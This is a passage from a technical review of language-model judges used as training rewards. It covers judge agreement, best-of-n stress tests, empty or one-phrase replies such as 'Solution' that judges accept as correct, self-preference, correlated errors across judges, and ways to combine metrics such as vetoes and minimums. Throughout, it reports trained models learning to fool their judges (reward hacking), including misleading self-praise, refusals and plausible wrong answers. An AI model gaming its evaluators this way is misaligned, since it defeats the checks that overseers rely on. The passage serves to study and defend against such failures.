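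This result weakens the case for using a stronger judge as the standard. A builder who picks a judge for its agreement with gpt-oss-120b, trains against it, and evaluates the trained model with gpt-oss-120b would seem to succeed at every stage. Adding GPT-4.1 as a second evaluator would have strengthened the mistaken conclusion. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have detected the trick.

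This also changes how to interpret the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses. A trick that worked on a small reasoning judge would then also work on the large gold judge. The non-reasoning judges probably had more weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so it could detect when models exploited them. If so, the reasoning judges made just as many exploitable errors, but the gold judge could not detect them.

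Liu and colleagues view the reasoning judges more favourably, concluding that supervising the reasoning process may matter more than supervising the final score. Both readings fit the data. Human ratings of outputs from each stage of training would help decide between them, but the study relies on the gold judge for that comparison.

### Copied reasoning, longer reasoning and pairwise verdicts

Further experiments varied one feature of the reasoning judges at a time. In one, the researchers skipped the stage in which the judges learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning and trained them by reinforcement learning alone. Agreement fell only from 85.94 to 85.10 for the 4-billion-parameter judge and from 89.34 to 85.99 for the larger one. But the models trained with these judges now showed the familiar pattern of high scores from the training judge and low scores from the gold judge, so reasoning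 before scoring was not enough by itself to prevent it.

The length of the reasoning mattered too. The researchers made three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge by copying the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort:

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Models trained on the low-effort judge reached high training rewards sooner and showed more severe reward hacking. The medium-effort judge gave better results, especially for Qwen2.5, but on average they were not as good as those from the high-effort judge. Here agreement did rank the judges correctly. It may be more useful for comparing versions of one judge than judges of different kinds.

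Reasoning was of limited benefit in small judges. Models trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart, but they still declined afterwards. When the judge was a Qwen3-4B reasoning model with no fine-tuning, the scores it gave rose quickly during training, but the gold judge's scores improved little.

The researchers also tested judges that choose the better of two answers. The reward for each answer was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The fine-tuned non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Training on the non-reasoning judge again ended in reward hacking. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the reasoning judge gave 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to o3, a frontier model at the time,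 on both. But the model had again learned to write outputs that mislead the judge, and pairwise judging had made this more effective.

Reasoning judges require a lot of compute. In the runs with single scores, four of the eight computing nodes ran only the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. These long runs encourage builders to test a judge in a short one, but a 300-step pilot would have ended well before the rapid rise that led the researchers to examine the outputs.

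### What benchmark accuracy is good for

Other studies also find that accuracy on a fixed test predicts little about training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained on it, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to different outcomes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a fine-tuned verifier for maths answers that did well in static tests, and better than it had before fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained learned to exploit this verifier, and training eventually collapsed. The original verifier and a simple rule-based one did not have this problem.

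Accuracy is a better guide when the judge only selects outputs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, finds that the benchmark's scores help predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, it calls a good score necessary but not sufficient. It recommends that builders reuse the recipe behind a high-ranking reward model in their own training setup, because the model itself may not suit that setup.

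*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, whereas many training algorithms also depend on the distances between them. Suppose a judge correctly scores three answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, from best to worst. Best-of-n picks the best answer, but an algorithm that uses the raw differences barely changes the model. GRPO partly avoids this by dividing the differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but this also magnifies any random noise in such close scores.

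Errors also do more harm when the trained model can learn to cause them, and an agreement score doesn't distinguish these from random errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, 40% of questions had their rewards reversed and a model's maths score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reward errors. In another, the reward accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

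### Outputs that contain no answer

The easiest systematic errors to test for are those a judge makes on outputs with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The trained model's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just an opening phrase such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was accepting them as correct even though it was given the reference answer.

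They then tested ten such replies, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on questions from five datasets. None of the replies contains an answer, so a judge should reject all of them. For comparison, the researchers measured agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, worst case |
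|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty replies more than four times as often. The agreement test could not detect this because its 500 answers were all genuine attempts at the questions.

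A judge's worst-case error rate matters more than its average, because a model in training can learn to use whichever phrase the judge wrongly accepts. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87.0% of olympiad questions, but "Solution" on 0.1%.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with fairly few false acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion made more false acceptances. Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the reply with the reference, cut the larger model's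 rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain reasoning questions.

The most effective fix was to add training data. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples to train a judge called Master-RM. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the fragments, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject. The added data did not reduce its agreement with people.

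These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A program that rejects empty or very short replies before judging also removes the simplest cases with almost no computation, but it would not have stopped Liu's Llama model, whose refusals were long. Passing this test shows that a judge resists the tricks on the list, but a model can find others during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that searched judges' own likely outputs for misleading tokens and pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This is an upper limit because more realistic additions to an answer worked much less often.

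### Preference for a judge's own family

In many self-training loops, the judge and the trained model are the same model or closely related, so the judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may be better than the alternatives, in which case it is right to prefer them.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study using medical questions, separates self-preference from answer quality by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. On one set of questions, every judge tested ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the preference seems to come mainly from the text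 itself.

Self-preference varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025), which separates bias from quality statistically, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own outputs too low. Llama and Mistral models did not favour other models in their own families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. It found self-preference in all of them, and a preference for related models in nine of twelve pairings of Qwen-based models.

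Under GRPO, an equal bonus for everything the trained model writes would cancel out. A judge that gives the largest bonus to the answers most like its own is a greater risk, because the model would learn to imitate the judge's style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) investigates response style and the data used in later training as factors in self-preference.

### Mistakes that the judge and the model share

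In addition to showing self-preference, a judge related to the trained model may share its factual errors. If the judge would make the same mistake as the model, it will probably accept the wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened considerably more often when the models came from the same developer or had the same base architecture, and also when both were individually accurate.

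The last finding complicates the usual advice to take a judge from another company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The average correlation between the errors of frontier judges from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini judges. The correlation was 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. But the pattern depends on the task. On a set of safety comparisons, the errors of Gemini judges were about as strongly correlated as those of open-weight judges (0.32 against 0.29).

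Even a different type of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with commercial "decision models" built for grading against rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one decision model made. Some of these may reflect problems with the human labels or unstated grading conventions rather than shared weaknesses, but the study could not separate these causes.

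The name of the developer is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the overlap. With an answer key, a builder can collect wrong answers from the trained model and from an unrelated model to the same questions, and see how many the candidate judge accepts. An outside judge from a third family should score them too, because one model's mistakes may simply be more convincing. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

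| | Trained model's wrong answers accepted | Unrelated model's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate judge, same family as the trained model | 60% | 45% |
| Outside judge | 50% | 42% |

The trained model's errors are 8 points more acceptable to the outside judge and 15 points more to the candidate judge. The extra 7 points suggest a family effect. Every answer in the comparison is wrong, so a difference in correctness can't explain the gap.

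### A test to run before training

These results suggest stress-testing a judge before spending money on training. The test needs a few hundred questions from the loop's own task, with an answer key, executable tests or people to grade the outputs. Liu's experiment shows why the labels shouldn't come from a stronger language model. The questions also shouldn't have been used to tune the judge, since tuning can overfit, as it did in PROCTOR.

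1. Have the starting model write many answers to each question, say 64, at the sampling temperature that training will use.
2. Score all of them with the candidate judge, using the exact prompt and parser planned for training.
3. For 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates per question, find the answer that the judge would select and check it against the trusted labels.
4. Plot the judge's average score and the true quality of the selected answers against the number of candidates.
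5. Score a set of worthless outputs, and report the false-positive rate for each kind separately.
6. Compare how often the judge accepts wrong answers from the trained model's family and from other families.

One batch of answers is enough for the whole curve. Rank the $N$ answers to a question from the lowest score ($i = 1$) to the highest ($i = N$). If there are no ties, the chance that answer $i$ has the top score in a random subset of $n$ is

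$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The expected quality of best-of-$n$ is the sum of each answer's true quality times the chance that the judge selects it from a random subset of $n$ answers. This estimate is less noisy than one based on a single subset. If people have to grade the outputs, it's cheaper to grade only the answers selected at each $n$, without telling the graders which $n$ each answer came from. Many judges give whole-number scores, which produce ties. Liu and colleagues got finer scores by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

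The judge's own score will always rise with $n$, because the procedure selects for it, but true quality should rise too. If true quality flattens early or falls, the judge is rewarding something else, and training will probably increase it. Zhou's coding judge would have failed this test, since its acceptance rate rose far more than the share of working programs. Plotting the share of questions with at least one correct candidate also helps, because no judge could do better than that. With 400 questions, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 2.5 points, so small differences between judges mean little.

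The worthless outputs should include blank replies, opening phrases alone, and fluent answers to a different question. Given Liu's findings, they should also include refusals of harmless requests and wrong answers that contain self-praise. A builder can add the same self-praise to correct answers to see whether their scores rise too.

A loophole on this list is not equally dangerous for every model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tried to predict, from measurements taken before training, which of a judge's errors a model would exploit. It tested this with a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the required box around the result. One model began to exploit this error at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which had not been prepared to write unboxed answers, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. A builder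 should therefore also count how often the starting model writes each kind of output. An output that the judge often overrates is an urgent problem if it is common, but may remain harmless for a whole run if it is rare.

The main limit of the best-of-n test is that it can miss rare tricks. If the starting model writes a trick that fools the judge once in a million answers, a test with 64 answers to each of 1,000 questions has only about a 6% chance of including one. Reinforcement learning can still reach the trick through intermediate steps that each raise the score a little. The strategy in Liu's experiment raised the score only after hundreds of updates, so that judge would probably have passed a best-of-64 test. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to reject a judge, but passing it mostly rules out failures that the starting model can already cause.

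Small training runs can supply some of the missing information. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking in models that learn to write code. The initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking would become dominant, and the timing varied even between repeats of the same run. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts the distribution of onset times for a new training setup. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. The simulator covers hacking that a detector can recognise, so it would need another way to recognise a trick that every available judge accepts. Liu and colleagues found such a trick by reading the outputs, and a builder can likewise read the highest-scoring answers from a pilot run.

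## Combining several metrics

A builder who finds a weakness in a judge can add a second metric instead of searching for a judge without weaknesses. The second metric helps if its errors differ from the first one's. The invented judge from earlier gives its highest score to bluffs, which make up 2% of a model's answers, and with 64 candidates per question it picks a bluff 72.6% of the time. Suppose a second judge also overrates 2% of answers, independently of the first, and an answer now needs a high score from both. Both judges overrate only 0.04% of answers, and the chance that 64 candidates include one of these is about 2.5%. If the two judges overrate the same answers, the chance stays at 72.6%.

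How the loop combines the scores also matters. If it adds them, a very high score from one judge can make up for a low score from the other, so the model can still raise its total by fooling just one judge.

### Five rules and three answers

Suppose judges A and B score answers from 0 to 10, and a program checks whether every quotation in an answer appears in the source document. The model has written three answers. P is sound but plain. Q is a poor answer that exploits a weakness of judge A. R is a poor answer that contains an invented quotation and exploits a weakness both judges share.

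| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Judge B | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Quotation check | pass | pass | fail |

Write $m_i$ for the score from judge $i$ and $\bar m$ for the average score. With equal weights $w_i$, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ and a floor of $\theta = 6$, the rules give:

| Rule | Formula | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i m_i$ | 6 | 7.5 | 7 | Q |
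| Minimum | $\min_i m_i$ | 6 | 5 | 7 | R |
| Mean minus variance penalty | $\bar m - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ | 6 | 4.4 | 7 | R |
| Maximise A with a floor under B | $m_A$ if $m_B \ge \theta$ | 6 | excluded | 7 | R |
| Veto, then minimum | $\min_i m_i$ if the check passes | 6 | 5 | excluded | P |

The weighted sum selects Q because judge A's score of 10 offsets judge B's 5. The next three rules prevent this offsetting but select R, which both judges overrate. Only the quotation check, which works differently from the judges, excludes R. The veto must be combined with a rule that prevents offsetting, because a veto followed by a weighted sum would have selected Q.

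Each of the careful rules has drawbacks. Under the minimum, one unduly harsh judge can give a good answer a low combined score, and raising any score but the lowest has no effect. Under the variance penalty, disagreement counts as a warning, which makes sense only if the metrics measure the same thing. An answer that scores 10 for accuracy and 4 for brevity is accurate but long, and the penalty still lowers its score. Lowering one score can also raise the combined score. If judge A gave Q an 8 instead of a 10, Q's combined score would rise from 4.4 to 5.4.

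A floor suits a requirement that the builder can state as a number, but the choice of number can change which answer wins. With a floor of 5 instead of 6, Q would have qualified and won. A veto suits a requirement that a program can check, such as PROCTOR's limits on prompt edits. But false alarms add up, so ten independent vetoes that each reject 2% of good answers together reject about 18% of them.

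### Putting scores on one scale

The minimum and the median compare scores from different judges directly, so the scores must be on a common scale. Reward models' scores can differ by an arbitrary amount on each question. If this offset puts judge A's scores five points below judge B's, A's score is always the minimum and B's has no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a term to their reward models' training objective that pulls the scores of the two responses in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

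For other judges, a builder can convert the scores using a set of labelled outputs. Afrin and Shihab (2026) keep this set separate from the training and final evaluation data in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They warn that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself make them safe to add up.

If one judge's scores are higher than another's by a constant amount, ranking by a weighted sum is unaffected, but a difference in spread does affect it. If judge A's scores for a question range over four points and judge B's over 0.4, A's scores determine almost every comparison when the weights are equal.

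### How much correlated judges add

Suppose $J$ judges make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is $\rho$. The error of their average score then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges that would do as well as the actual panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers. At that correlation, three judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, nine are equivalent to 2.1, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.4.

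Afrin and Shihab use this to bound how much judge errors can inflate the score of the answer chosen by best-of-n selection. If the errors are normally distributed and $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. With 64 candidates, the limit is 2.9σ for one judge, where σ is the standard deviation of a single judge's error, 2.0σ for nine judges with a correlation of 0.42, and 1.9σ for an unlimited number of them. Adding more judges of the same kind therefore soon does little to lower the limit.

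Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. Its expected size is $\sigma^2\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$, which falls as the correlation rises. If three judges all give an answer 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three are overrating it by five points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that a builder needs an outside anchor or a further assumption about the errors.

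A stronger judge is an imperfect anchor. When it overrates an answer, every judge in the panel appears to have underrated it, which looks like an error the panel shares. If two anchors have errors that are independent of each other and of the panel's, a builder can remove this distortion by calculating the judges' errors against each anchor and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. Two related language models are unlikely to meet that condition, but an exact checker and a judge come closer to it.

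### Ensembles of reward models

The first experiments on panels as training rewards used nearly identical reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of the earlier overoptimisation experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, using the same pretrained model and data and varying only the random seed. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

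They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a variance penalty. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy, because a large enough error by one reward model still raises the average.

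Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, and the trained model ended up considerably worse. In these experiments, the ensemble mainly helped by letting the model move further from its starting point before quality fell.

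Eisenstein and colleagues at Google varied how different the ensemble members were. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helping users in dialogue and writing summaries that stick to the facts.

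On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different outputs more than half the time on the first two tasks. When one model picked an output, others from the same pretrained model tended to overrate it too, while those from a different pretraining run scored it much lower. This difference did not shrink as the models grew. The pretraining runs differed only in their random seed, which was enough to give the models partly different errors.

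The team then built ensembles of five reward models, some with members that differed in pretraining and others with members that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds outperformed single reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining generalised better. Some errors remained in every ensemble because all the members made them. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the dialogue models overused formulaic answer formats.

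Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked well, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. The second group used different language models, and human preference labels instead of labels from a gold model, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Builders therefore have reason to test the minimum on their own task.

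Ensembles can require too much compute, particularly when their members are pretrained separately. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three scoring layers that achieved gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other designs that need less compute, including averaging the weights of several reward models into one. These designs save compute by making the members share more parameters, so a builder should check that the members still make different errors.

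### Metrics that measure different things

The members of these ensembles all estimated the same quality. A builder may instead combine metrics for different qualities, and each may stop being useful at a different point in training. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One metric, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

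Training on either metric alone first raised and then lowered an independent evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the proxy point. Because the metrics were correlated, the best combination of values differed from the two separate proxy points. A builder therefore can't find each metric's stopping point separately and expect both to hold when training on both metrics together.

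Their method replaces fixed weights with weights that change during training. Let $v_i$ be the model's average score on metric $i$, $\theta_i$ the threshold for that metric, and $v_0$ the main objective. The model maximises

$$v_0+\sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i),$$

while a second update adjusts the weights $\mu_i$. If a metric is below its threshold, its weight rises. Once it is above the threshold, its weight falls, to zero in one version. In another version the weight can become negative, so that the model loses reward for overshooting. For $v_0$, Moskovitz and colleagues propose staying close to the original model, which gives the model no reason to push any metric further than necessary.

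They report better evaluation performance with this approach. But it needs a trusted evaluation to locate the thresholds, and they used an average of other automatic text metrics. The thresholds also apply to averages over many outputs, so a model could meet a floor of 6 by scoring 10 on half its answers and 2 on the rest. A requirement that every output must satisfy still needs a veto.

### Panels from different developers

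Judges from different developers may differ more than reward models with different seeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on grade-school maths with four evaluators: the Qwen model in training and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was their average log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked about a solution. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

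Averaging log-probabilities penalizes a single low score more than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the combined value corresponds to a probability of 0.16, whereas the ordinary average is 0.68. One evaluator's firm rejection should therefore have lowered the reward considerably. The reward kept rising, which suggests that the evaluators were increasingly accepting the same wrong solutions.

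Panels of judges deal better with errors that affect one judge at a time than with errors they all share. *RoPoLL* (2026) replaces up to half of the individual scores in three-judge panels with bad ones and compares the mean, the median and a more robust rule. If the scores are 7, 7 and a faulty 0, the mean is 4.7 but the median is still 7. The median therefore protects against a parser fault or an occasional lapse by one judge, but if all three judges overrate an answer, the median will be too high as well.

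Zhou tested the strictest possible panel on the wrong answers from the self-play loop in grade-school maths. The panel accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted it. In these results the Qwen judge supplied the training reward, and the other two only checked the answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the self-judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
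| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel, all three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). It actually accepted 55%, the lowest rate among three seeds, which averaged 65%. The panel's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

The same multiplication for the answers before training gives 24%, but the actual figure was 44%, so shared errors account for much of the panel's weakness at the start. By the end, two of the three judges accepted more than 90% of wrong answers, so the panel would have been nearly useless even if the judges' errors had been independent. Compared with using the Llama judge alone, adding the other two judges rejected only another 4% of wrong answers before training and under 2% after it.

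Training created many of the shared errors. After training, all three judges accepted 255 answers whose earlier versions they had not unanimously accepted. For 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the earlier version. Even before any training, a panel of three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs on coding problems, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent.

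Zhou then made the panel's verdict the training reward. The panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%, averaged over three seeds, and accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. That judge is from the same family as the trained model, so it isn't a fully independent check, but the result shows that the model had learned more than a trick specific to the three panel members.

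### Why no voting rule fixes a shared error

Zhou argues that this failure doesn't depend on the choice of voting rule. The argument makes these assumptions:

- Each wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, $s$.
- The probability $q_i(s)$ that judge $i$ accepts the answer never falls as $s$ rises.
- For answers of equal plausibility, the judges' verdicts are independent.
- The rule is monotone, meaning that changing one judge's vote from "reject" to "accept" can never change the panel's verdict from "accept" to "reject". It also accepts whatever all the judges accept.

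Unanimity, majority voting and a threshold on the weighted votes are all monotone. Under any such rule, the panel accepts an answer at least as often as all its judges do, so its acceptance probability is at least

$$\prod_i q_i(s).$$

If each judge almost always accepts a sufficiently plausible wrong answer, the product of their acceptance probabilities is close to 1, so the panel almost always accepts it too. If three judges each independently accept such an answer 99% of the time, even the unanimous rule accepts it 97% of the time. Greater plausibility never lowers the acceptance probability under any of these rules, so a model that learns to write more plausible errors becomes more likely to have them accepted under all of the rules.

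The panel looks safer before training because many of the model's wrong answers are still clumsy enough for the judges to reject. Suppose half of the wrong answers are clumsy, and each of three judges accepts them 20% of the time. The other half are polished, and each judge accepts them 90% of the time. Each judge then accepts 55% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were fully independent, all three would accept 0.55³, or 17%, of wrong answers. If their errors are independent only within each type of answer, all three accept 37%, the average of 0.2³ and 0.9³. If training makes all the wrong answers polished, that share rises to 73%.

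The mathematical result nearly restates its assumptions, because a rule that accepts whatever every judge accepts can't reject an error that fools every judge. Only experiments can show whether a loop can reach such errors. The Llama judge still rejected 43% of the wrong answers after the model was trained against the Qwen judge, so those answers did not fool the whole panel. Real judges may also respond to several features of an answer, and an answer plausible to one may not be plausible to another.

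Non-monotone rules do not easily avoid the problem either. The mean minus a variance penalty can fall when one judge raises its score, so the proof does not cover it. But the penalty is zero when all the judges give the same high score. A rule that rejected answers with unanimous high scores would also reject the clearest correct answers.

Replacing a judge can work when changing the combination rule does not. A unanimous panel remains monotone if one member is a test suite, or a solver that works out its own answer without seeing the model's. That member's acceptance rate does not rise with plausibility, so the product of the members' rates stays low. Builders should therefore look for one metric that works in a different way before adding a fourth judge that reads and grades the answer.

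### Many criteria, one judge

A rubric can make one judge look like several metrics. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, drew about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents and used 70% of them to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A large language model wrote each question's rubric, with five to ten weighted criteria. During training, a smaller frozen judge saw the source passage, the rubric and the answer, while the trained model saw only the question. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the judge awards $s_j$ points for it, the reward is

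$$r=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A weighted average of several criteria gives partial credit, which is useful early in training when no answer is fully right. It can also average out noise. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, the error variance is lower than that of a single criterion by a factor of $M_{\text{eff}} = (\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. Five criteria with weights of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 reduce the variance as much as about 3.6 equally weighted ones would.

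Bhattarai and colleagues point out that averaging does not remove systematic or correlated errors. Correlated errors are likely in their system because one call to one judge produced all the criterion scores. A confident tone, for example, may raise the scores for accuracy, use of evidence and completeness together. The formula for correlated judges also applies to criteria: with a correlation of 0.5 between errors, eight equal criteria are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. The single judge is still the main source of error. Detailed rubrics also failed to prevent reward hacking of the fine-tuned judge that Liu and colleagues tested.

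The same judge that had supplied the reward gave the trained model 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions. The model's gains on four maths and science benchmarks that did not rely on the rubrics are stronger evidence of improvement. Those gains support using rubrics as a training signal, but they don't measure how much the rubric score was inflated.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. If the central claim has a weight of 4 and the other criteria have weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, an answer that gets the central claim wrong can still score 60% by satisfying everything else. If the central claim is essential, the builder can make it a requirement and add up the remaining criteria only for answers that meet it.

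A second judge can show whether a gain is specific to the first. In a loop described in *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini model graded reviews against a rubric, and a language model used the failed criteria to rewrite the instructions for producing reviews. On a fresh set graded by GPT-5.4-mini, the average score was 0.58 with the original vague instructions, 0.74 with the rewritten ones, and 0.78 with expert-curated ones. Both graders used the same rubric, so this check would miss any fault in the criteria.

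### Double Ratchet: a metric made of small checks

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a metric mostly from programs, which are less likely than a second language model to share the errors of the model being graded. Their system, Double Ratchet, has two loops. One improves an agent's "skills", which are written instructions that the system adds to the prompt of a frozen language model. The other improves the metric that grades the agent's practice attempts.

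The metric consists of small detectors that each check for one kind of defect and return "defect", "clean" or no verdict. Some inspect the text, some run the code or query, and some ask a language model a narrow question. The metric combines their results with "any", "all" or "at least $K$ of these". On Python problems, for example, the final metric failed an answer if the code crashed, printed its result without returning it, or did not match the specification. Each of these three detectors is a veto in the terms of the earlier table.

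The system divides the tasks into three sets. Between 59 and 73 training tasks have no labels. Ten anchored tasks have reference answers, and a language model compares outputs with the references to label five failures and five successes. A locked set of 40 to 48 tasks serves to measure the results. One round of improving the metric goes like this:

1. The loop collects bad anchored outputs that the current metric passes, along with unlabelled outputs on which the detectors disagree or have no opinion.
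2. A language model groups these by type of failure and writes a new detector for each recurring type.
3. The loop admits a detector only if it flags at least half the outputs in its group and none of a set of known good outputs. If its group came only from unlabelled outputs, the detector stays on probation until it improves agreement with the anchored labels.
4. The loop tries new combinations of detectors and keeps the best.
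5. It removes detectors that contribute nothing.

The score for a combination $e$ in step 4 is

$$S(e)=A_{\text{anchor}}(e)\cdot A_{\text{pool}}(e)^{w}-\lambda\,C(e),$$

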